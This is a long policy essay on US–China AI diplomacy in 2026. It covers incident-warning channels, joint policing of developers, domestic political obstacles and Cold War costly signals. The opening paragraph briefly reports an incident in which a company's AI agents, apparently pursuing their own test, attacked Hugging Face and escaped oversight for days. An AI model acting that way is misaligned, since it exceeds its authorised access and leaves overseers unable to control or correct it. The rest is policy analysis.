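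Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, called the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. She thinks Washington could influence Beijing just by honestly showing it what American developers observe. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, includes her remarks and proposes opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack. The attack shows that a leading company can lose track of its systems for days. It doesn't show that AI would try to seize power, since the agents were apparently focused on their own test.

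### September to December 2026

The two governments approached the autumn talks with different aims. In late August Bessent again wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, in a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms, asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally.

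In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents to He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and Xi accepted the proposal in Washington that week. They agreed on a channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but left unclear which incidents would call for a warning (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to China's account of the talks, Xi also told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). That is the closest Xi has publicly come to offering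 joint policing, though he did not say who would be policed.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent predicted that the two sides would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. But the incident channel was still not working a few days later. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

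Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI must not act on its own in major military operations. VOA found that neither government put this in a written statement, and China's summary of the meeting mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outsiders therefore know the agreement only from Bessent's description, and Beijing could dispute it as easily as South Korea later disputed the "three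 no's".

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also adopt "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). News accounts of Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation but mention no separate session of officials and technical experts, so the dialogue may not have properly begun.

The two militaries have been more active. One working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and another met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

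### What shared fear could supply

A shared fear of losing control of AI could help joint policing in two ways. If an uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, the United States and China each gain whenever the other stops one of its own companies from building it. A country that fears such an AI should also be less tempted to build one secretly.

The second effect depends on how dangerous a government thinks its own project would be. Let G be what it expects to gain from a secret project, H the harm an uncontrolled AI would do to it, and *a* the extra probability of that harm that it thinks its project would create. Cheating pays when

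G > *a*H.

If G is 5 and H is 100, a government that thinks its own project adds a 10 percent chance of disaster expects to lose 10 and gain 5 by cheating, so it holds back. If it thinks the added chance is only 2 percent, it expects to lose 2 and gain 5, so it cheats. It may be equally afraid of uncontrolled AI in both cases. Fear of its rival's projects gives it a reason to want them stopped, but it has a reason to stop its own only if it fears those as well.

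The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other as long as both understand the danger. This could be true if both feared the danger enough. In the earlier illustration of a shared danger, their fear would have to lower the payoff from neither side enforcing (P) from −2 to below −8, the payoff from being betrayed (S). Each government would then prefer enforcing alone to neither side enforcing.

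But a power would reach that point only if its own enforcement removed much of the danger. In late 2026, most of the danger of losing control probably comes from the most capable models, which American and Chinese companies build. If China left its own laboratories alone, American pressure on developers in France or India would make Americans only slightly safer. Each power therefore needs, above all, for the other to police the leading companies in its own country.

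The think tank also proposes that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American research to build safer models, which Americans use too. This kind of cooperation requires little trust, although methods that make a model more obedient may also make it a better commercial product.

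### Whose AI each government fears

American and Chinese leaders were at least worried about AI in the same months, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were not worried about China's bomb at the same time. But the American and Chinese leaders may have been worried about different AI systems.

Bessent's remarks suggest that he trusts American laboratories and fears Chinese ones. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he argued that the United States is best protected if its own laboratories stay in the lead. He also claimed, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that every AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that people had to watch it.

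The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders have the opposite view: they believe they have their own laboratories under control and mostly fear that an American company will rush out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is plausible, but it is a guess about a secretive leadership, and there is some evidence that Beijing also worries about Chinese AI. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the government has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reports that Bessent described China as having had an "epiphany" about the dangers of its open models, though he had an interest in saying so because he wants those models restricted.

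If each government trusts its own developers and distrusts the other's, fear of losing control can make both develop AI faster. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress sees some hope in that remark, since Chinese cooperation would remove his stated objection, but it admits that his position might not change. Trump's comment after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests that the position would not change. A president who believes this has to weigh the danger of losing control against the danger of coming second.

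The talks themselves are weak evidence that either government fears losing control of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump feels free to approve them because he is confident of the American lead. Beijing wants to prevent further chip controls, and one economist in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* calls Trump "Xi's best option". Agreeing to discuss AI safety is an easy way for Beijing to keep him friendly.

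### A ladder of cooperation

Two governments that wanted to police AI together would probably have to build up to it in steps, each requiring more trust than the one before:

| Step | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Common definitions of an incident and a dangerous ability | Both endorse human control, with no public definitions |
| Incident warning | Companies that report to their governments, and officials ready to pass the news on | Agreed in September, not working by mid-November |
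| Common tests | Tests that both countries run on their models, with results each can believe | A planned exchange of methods |
| Shared intelligence on third parties | Tips about other developers, at some risk to sources | None announced |
| Joint action | Coordinated sanctions, shutdowns or arrests | None announced |

The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry went on calling it AI. That difference is harmless, but the two governments also have no definition of an incident, which is a problem. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects governments to warn each other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts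 down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would count as an incident by Triolo's description but might not by Chan's.

A government also can't pass on a warning it never receives. Delo notes that no federal law requires American AI companies to report safety incidents. The voluntary accord that six of them signed with the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadlines for telling a regulator. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share supervision, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. Triolo thinks both countries would first need domestic reporting systems, and then an agreed threshold and technical staff.

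The delay alone is not a sign of bad faith. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line running ten weeks later, but they only had to install teleprinters. It is less certain that anyone would answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that did answer might also doubt what it heard, because the other could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

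Exchanging test methods would be useful, but running common tests would be a bigger step, because each side would have to believe the other's results. The US government is poorly equipped to test even its own companies' models. Its AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

The United States cooperates more closely with other partners. On 15 November the State Department announced that Washington and nine members of Pax Silica, including India and Japan, had agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This agreement is aimed partly at China, as is Washington's pressure on host countries such as Malaysia, but joint policing would need China as a partner.

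### How ambitious the talks should be

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the talks to produce safety agreements that would probably place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. He would keep them separate from chip controls, which he wants Washington to tighten. After the September summit, he judged that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is behind in AI but still close enough to believe it can catch up. The Shenzhen meeting mostly supports this view, since it added only unwritten promises.

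Xi endorsed cooperation on AI safety three days after Washington released its rule on renting chips abroad, even though his ministries had objected to the rule. So Beijing can cooperate on safety while disputing chip controls, at least while cooperation requires it to give up almost nothing. It might well refuse to accept limits on its AI while Washington tried to increase its lead, as Moscow refused the Baruch Plan.

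Triolo wants the governments to set red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation, and for stolen models and use by third parties. He comes closest to proposing joint policing, but a red line for third parties does not settle who would enforce it.

MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much too soon. They want technical experts to exchange ways of testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it saw the need for it, as Biden and Xi did with nuclear weapons. Red lines might follow once the two countries had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would not use the talks to press China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its companies.

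They are probably right about where to start, because a government that adopts a measure for its own safety doesn't need to trust its partner. But parallel action is unlikely to produce enough policing of third parties, because each power would still prefer to leave the burden to the other. To get more, the two powers would have to bargain over which of them would stop which third parties, and a bargain that left out open models would not cover the AI that Bessent most wants to stop.

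## Domestic politics in Washington and Beijing

Any agreement over who polices whom would also have to overcome opposition within both governments. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance, and it could impose the same restriction on officials who deal with AI.

### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, put a ban on the agency's bilateral cooperation with China into a spending law in April 2011. He objected to Chinese espionage and human rights abuses. Congress has renewed the ban in spending bills ever since. The version that went before the House in January 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) bars NASA from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company, or to host official Chinese visitors. NASA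 can exempt an activity by certifying, after consulting the FBI, that it would not give China sensitive technology or data and would not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights violations. NASA must send Congress the certification 30 days in advance.

Officials have sometimes applied the ban more strictly than its text requires. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on its Kepler telescope, and some American astronomers boycotted the event. Wolf himself pointed out that the law didn't cover multilateral meetings, and NASA backed down. In 2019 NASA used the exemption to observe China's Chang'e 4 lander on the far side of the Moon. China had planned its own space station since 1992, although critics say the amendment pushed it to build one.

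The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps write American AI policy. The office met Chinese officials in May 2011 anyway. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally forbid such diplomacy, but Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. No court has settled whether Congress can forbid such diplomacy.

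The ban does not apply to the Treasury, whose secretary has led the AI talks. The Commerce Department, which runs the government's AI testing centre, only has to report its employees' official trips to China every quarter. Congress could extend the ban to both departments with one sentence in a spending bill, and the extension would probably last. A president who disliked it would have to veto the whole bill, and a member of Congress who tried to remove it would have to defend helping China. The NASA ban has also survived because it hurts few people other than some scientists.

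### The price of the Senate's consent

A president who wanted joint policing to outlast him would probably submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, and neither party has held that many seats since 1967. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Senators could argue that the law covers an AI freeze.

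The 1963 test ban shows what a president may have to concede to win the Senate's consent to a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the ban on condition that the United States kept testing vigorously underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, and got better at detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy promised senators these safeguards in writing, and on 24 September they approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

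Generals and senators might demand similar safeguards for an AI freeze, such as an exemption for military research, chips kept ready for a restart, and more spying on China. Early detection and a quick restart would reduce how much the United States needed to trust China, but they would also make Beijing wonder whether Washington was preparing to break out of the freeze. The military exemption would be the worst of the three, because a military AI project could escape control as easily as a civilian one. The test ban allowed underground tests, but moving tests underground still prevented most of the fallout that had led the public to support a ban.

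More recent presidents have traded concessions for votes in the same way. *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes how Barack Obama won Senate approval of New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, in December 2010. He promised billions of dollars to modernise the American arsenal, the main demand of Jon Kyl, the Republicans' leading senator on the treaty. Kyl voted against it anyway, but enough other Republicans voted for it. Kreps and colleagues think that, because of polarisation, presidents now have to concede more to win votes.

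When Senate approval is too hard to win, a president can make an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote but which a successor can drop. Obama did this with the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. While he was still negotiating, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke it, and in 2018 Trump withdrew. Senate approval doesn't make a treaty permanent either. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 without asking the Senate, although it had lasted 30 years.

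Beijing therefore has to judge future presidents as well as the present one. Suppose it puts the chance that this administration is trustworthy at 0.9, and the chance that the next one keeps the deal at 0.6. The chance of both is 0.54, below the 0.67 threshold in the original illustration. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because open withdrawal does less harm than secret cheating. The year's notice of withdrawal in MIRI's draft agreement would reduce the harm further.

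### Secrets, bills and money

A 1999 law bars the Pentagon from exchanges with the Chinese military that would reveal certain advanced American capabilities. It lists 12 sensitive areas, including surveillance operations and the release of classified information. Civilian agencies have more freedom and have shared intelligence with China before. From about 1980, the CIA and its Chinese counterparts ran listening posts in Xinjiang that monitored Soviet missile tests. Both governments then saw the Soviet Union as their main enemy, and no AI developer in a third country worries them nearly as much today.

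Some bills in Congress would make a bargain with Beijing more difficult. In January 2026 a House committee approved one that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Under such a law, a president who promised chips to Beijing in return for enforcement could not be sure of delivering them. In January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research with Chinese organisations. If Congress passed it, engineers might break the law by testing models with Chinese colleagues.

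American companies disagree about AI rules and chip sales to China. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it might welcome chip sales as compensation for a freeze, but the freeze itself would reduce demand for its products. Anthropic wants slower development and tighter chip controls. Leading the Future, a political fund that investors and OpenAI's president helped to launch in 2025 with more than $100 million, campaigns against strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Trump seems receptive to the investors' concerns. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026).

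### Obstacles in Beijing

Chinese leaders can also get into trouble at home for conceding too much, even though they don't need 67 senators to approve a treaty. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji offered large concessions in Washington to get China into the World Trade Organization. The Clinton administration turned them down and published them, and Chinese officials who protected the affected industries accused Zhu of giving away too much. The two countries didn't reach a deal until November. Xi Jinping is much more powerful than Zhu was, but he too would rely on officials with interests of their own.

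Several Chinese ministries would have a say in joint policing. The foreign ministry negotiates, the commerce ministry runs export controls, and the cyberspace regulator supervises public AI services. The planning and industry ministries promote AI, while the state security ministry and the army guard their own projects. In August 2025 the government set a target of over 70 percent adoption for AI agents and devices by 2027. An official whose career depends on such targets has little reason to close a promising company because Washington complained. China's diplomats had a similar problem in the 1990s, when a subsidiary of the state nuclear corporation sold ring magnets to Pakistan.

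Since 1954 Chinese leaders have also called non-interference in other countries' internal affairs a basic principle of their foreign policy. Taken literally, this principle would rule out sabotaging an Indian data centre and probably threatening India with sanctions. But Beijing makes exceptions when the United Nations authorises an action or the host country consents. It voted for UN sanctions after each of North Korea's six nuclear tests, and since 2011 its police have patrolled the Mekong with Laos, Myanmar and Thailand. Beijing would therefore probably prefer to police AI through the Security Council. However, France and Russia also have vetoes there, and France could use its veto to protect the French AI company Mistral.

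Chinese officials use the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for American laws that apply outside the United States. Rules issued in January 2021 let China's commerce ministry forbid Chinese companies to obey foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict their business with third countries. The ministry could, for example, stop a Chinese cloud company from dropping a Malaysian customer just because Washington had blacklisted that customer. A law passed that June forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. Other laws require official approval before anyone gives data stored in China, which could include an AI company's logs, to foreign police.

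These laws are less of an obstacle than they look. The January 2021 rules exempt measures under international agreements that China has joined. A written agreement would therefore remove much of the problem, though an unwritten understanding like the one in Shenzhen would not. Beijing has also made similar claims. In October 2025 it asserted control over some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the rule a month later. It may object less to the method than to Washington using it against China.

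Beijing would find it harder to explain joint policing to developing countries, which it wants to lead. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, to be based in Shanghai. If Beijing helped Washington shut down a Brazilian or Indian project, many developing countries would feel betrayed. Khrushchev had similar reasons for not plotting with Kennedy against China in 1963. Beijing could reduce their resentment by insisting that countries which accept the limits get access to computing, as MIRI's draft proposes.

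### Whether a hawk can make the deal more easily

Richard Nixon had spent his career attacking communism, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it when he visited Beijing in 1972. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested whether hawks have this advantage. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe an experiment from April and May 2017 in which a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens read about an imaginary President Richards in 2027. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described Richards as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half of the participants then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises in the Arctic, and the other half read that he had left things as they were.

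The friendly gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if Richards was a dove but by only 12 if he was a hawk. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove still lost support. Participants were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when a hawk made it, and making it caused the hawk to seem more moderate.

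But a hawk's reputation can hurt him abroad. In 2021 the same researchers surveyed 2,186 Americans about an imaginary Russian leader who was closing either one or five of his country's seven Arctic bases. Among those who read that he was closing one, about 30 percent wanted the United States to close bases in return if he was a hawk, compared with 46 percent if he was a dove. In a version where Russia remained stronger in the Arctic, only about 17 to 20 percent wanted to close bases in return, whatever his reputation. If Chinese officials think the same way, China, which is behind in AI, will be slow to match an American concession.

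Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less than their president about foreign affairs, so they look at his reputation. In some autocracies, senior officials can restrain the leader, but they are well informed and don't need to rely on his reputation. Goldfien therefore expects the best pairing to be a hawk in a democracy and a dove in an autocracy, as when Ronald Reagan dealt with Mikhail Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Both cases ended in peace, so they can't show how often other pairings fail. Nixon, also a hawk, was received by Mao, who was hardly a dove. But if Goldfien is right, Xi's tough reputation won't help him sell a deal in Beijing, and it may make Americans doubt him.

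Trump doesn't fit the experiment neatly, because its President Richards had a clear reputation to act against, while Trump's statements on AI regulation have been mixed. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. Soon afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. *The Ratification Premium* points out that the labels lose their meaning if leaders regularly act against type.

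In 2018 Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's hawkishness would probably help him at home in his talks with North Korea. Kreps and colleagues replied that a hawk may be unwilling to make the concessions a deal needs, and that many Democratic voters would reject an agreement because it was his. That second objection applies to AI too, since 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how Trump handles it, according to the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He probably has more of an advantage in the Senate, where Republicans seldom defy him and Democrats who want limits on AI would find it awkward to vote against an agreement that sets some.

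### Public opinion and Congress

Most Americans say they would work with China on AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In September 2026 YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce catastrophic threats. 余 reports in *民意反差* that 79 percent thought cooperating with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism served American security. Asked to choose between working with China to reduce AI's risks and advancing AI as fast as possible, 85 percent preferred to work with China. The first question grouped AI with two older fears, and the second, at least as 余 reports it, didn't mention that the United States might lose its lead.

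Politico's poll that month found that 63 percent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In April, most voters had said they preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The results may differ simply because "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down.

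In June, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). In the same survey, 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead and 12 percent thought the United States was. A president who defended a freeze as a way to preserve the American lead would first have to convince many Americans that the United States was ahead.

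Pollsters have not asked Americans about joint policing, such as whether they would help China close a French or Indian company. The closest question is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), where 55 percent of 1,007 likely voters supported coordinating standards with allies. In the same survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls to keep AI from adversaries.

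Chinese polls on AI cooperation are scarce. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, only 17 percent of Chinese respondents called the United States a friend of China. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 percent of its Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Chinese leaders would therefore hear less public demand for a freeze than American leaders do, although people in China may be careful about what they tell pollsters.

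VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this "can't wait until 2027". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building such systems. But when the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, they preferred the standards by 66 percent to 21. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, has a narrower aim. In June he introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in the military's use of AI. They would write into American law something close to what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen.

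Fear of AI doesn't necessarily make a member of Congress willing to work with Beijing. In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing of advanced AI, but Hawley also wants to ban joint research with China. To reach 67 votes, a president would probably need some senators who, like Hawley, distrust both the AI companies and China.

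## Costly signals: Gorbachev's concessions and what AI rivals could do

Senators who distrust China would want evidence of its good faith before voting for an agreement, and Chinese officials would want the same from Washington. Speeches are poor evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Between 1985 and 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to win over suspicious Americans with concessions. Only some of these persuaded them, and comparing those with the rest helps in judging how the United States and China could show good faith on AI.

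### Why some concessions persuade

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out a theory of reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a book five years later. In his theory, a concession reassures the other side if a trustworthy state would make it and an untrustworthy one would not. It therefore has to involve a sacrifice, but not one so large that a trustworthy state would be afraid to make it. Kydd's main result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if such states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

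A state cannot prove it is honest just by wasting money. In the payoffs used earlier, an honest state gains 8 by winning its partner's cooperation (R − P = 10 − 2), while a cheat that values exploitation at 12 gains 10 by fooling the partner. A gesture that cost each of them 9 would deter the honest state but not the cheat, and one that cost less than 8 would deter neither. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) reach a similar conclusion when they ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a government that did intend to threaten its rivals would gladly match any payment made in advance, because it would have even more to gain from being left alone until it was ready.

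A concession works better if it destroys something a cheat would need. Suppose a state loses 3 by giving up weapons, and exploiting its partner without those weapons would be worth only 4. An honest state would still come out 5 ahead, but a cheat would lose 3 to gain 2, so it would keep its weapons.

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more cautious method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state would announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out on schedule whether or not its rival responded, and invite the rival to do something similar. It would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, and would take bigger steps only if the rival reciprocated. The first steps would be safe enough for a nervous government to take, but a dishonest government could take them too. By Kydd's reasoning, the steps therefore have to grow until a dishonest government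 would rather stop than take the next one.

### What Gorbachev gave up

In August 1985, five months after coming to power, Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing and dismissed the halt as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times before resuming tests in February 1987. A government that intended to cheat could have done all this, since its engineers could prepare new tests during the halt and carry them out whenever they liked.

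The moratorium did impress Americans who already wanted to stop testing. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for most American tests, though it backed down before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik that October. Gorbachev also let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Soviets had objected to foreign inspectors for four decades, so this was probably more informative than the moratorium.

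In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Gorbachev had dropped his demands that the treaty count British and French missiles and that Reagan limit his missile defence programme. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, and they permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country.

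The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to five. In Moscow in May 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still considered the Soviet Union an evil empire, and he said he had been talking about "another time, another era". He and Gorbachev were by then holding their fourth summit, so the treaty alone doesn't explain his change of view. It also removed only a few percent of the two countries' nuclear warheads. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger had warned in April 1987 that withdrawing the missiles would leave western Europe facing much larger Soviet armies, and the treaty did not address that objection.

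Gorbachev announced the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1988 and completed it a year later. The withdrawal was easy to observe, and it counted against the belief, common among American conservatives, that Moscow would never abandon a communist government it had installed. But the Soviets had lost more than 14,000 soldiers in a war they were not winning, so even an aggressive government might have left.

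On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in return. The Soviets would have needed those tanks to invade West Germany, and had relied on such forces to keep their client states obedient. Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the announcement the most significant step since the founding of NATO.

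The incoming president, George H. W. Bush, was less sure and ordered a policy review that took months. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western allies. Most of the remaining doubters changed their minds only after Gorbachev accepted a non-communist government in Poland that August and kept his troops in barracks when the Berlin Wall opened in November. By then he had given up most of what an aggressive Soviet Union would have wanted to keep.

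In *Realism and the End of the Cold War* (1995), William Wohlforth argued instead that Soviet decline drove the retreat. The economy was barely growing, and by common Western estimates the armed forces consumed about 15 percent of its output, so even a leader with no goodwill towards the United States might have cut them. Decline probably made Gorbachev look for savings, and that explains the troop cuts and the Afghan withdrawal well. It explains the inspections less well, because he could have made cuts without letting Americans check them, and letting them stand outside a missile plant saved no money.

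### The same signal, read by two people

The argument about Soviet decline was also an argument about how much anyone should have learned from the concessions. Suppose an American official puts the chance that Moscow is trustworthy at 0.4. She thinks that a trustworthy government would make a certain concession 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 30 percent of the time. When Moscow makes it, her estimate becomes

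(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67,

which just reaches the trust threshold in the original illustration. Her colleague also starts at 0.4, but he thinks that a Soviet Union in decline would make the concession 80 percent of the time even if it were untrustworthy. His estimate becomes

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43.

Although both watched the same tanks leave, he would need to see ten such concessions, each independent of the others, to become as confident as she is after one. This is a problem for Osgood's method, because a long series of small steps may never convince an observer who thinks any state would take them, trustworthy or not.

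If Moscow does not make the concession, her estimate falls to 0.09 and his to 0.25. His estimate can therefore fall by 0.15 but rise by only 0.03. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found a similar imbalance. Participants saw it as hostile when another country mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the country removed even a large part. The researcher calls this a negativity bias. Some of it may be sound reasoning by people who think hostile states often make friendly gestures.

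Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, used the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to test how Americans with different outlooks read costly signals. Those who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds most, so the signals widened the gap between hawks and doves. Similarly, the test moratorium swayed the House in 1986 but not the White House. The study's surveys were of the public, and officials with access to intelligence might respond differently, but Scowcroft's reaction to the troop cuts suggests that many do not.

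The result matters for an old dispute about whether rivals can build trust. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it as a dispute between pessimists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, and optimists, who think honest states can always find a signal costly enough to be believed and safe enough to send. Kertzer and his co-authors suggest that a signal may meet that standard for one audience but not another, so the sender has to know whom it is trying to convince.

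Some concessions also make a deal more acceptable to people who doubt the other side's sincerity. Withdrawing 5,000 tanks made a surprise attack harder whatever Gorbachev intended. In the earlier illustration, raising the payoff from being betrayed from −6 to −1 lowered the threshold to 0.43. The sceptical colleague would then be barely willing to accept a deal, although his opinion of Moscow has hardly changed.

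### Signals open to Washington and Beijing

Pausing a training run is the nearest equivalent of the test moratorium, and it has much the same weakness. A country that planned to cheat would lose only a few weeks, could use the idle chips for other work, and could restart without the rival noticing. A pause would be a stronger signal if it lasted for much of the American lead of roughly six months and the rival's inspectors could confirm it.

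Disclosure also proves little unless the rival can check it. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their AI has become. A country that wanted to cheat could leave a secret site off its list, but a satellite might find a large one. It could more safely claim that last year's model was its best. Reporting an accident that is already in the newspapers proves nothing, but a Chinese admission that an army laboratory had lost control of a model would be hard to explain as a trick.

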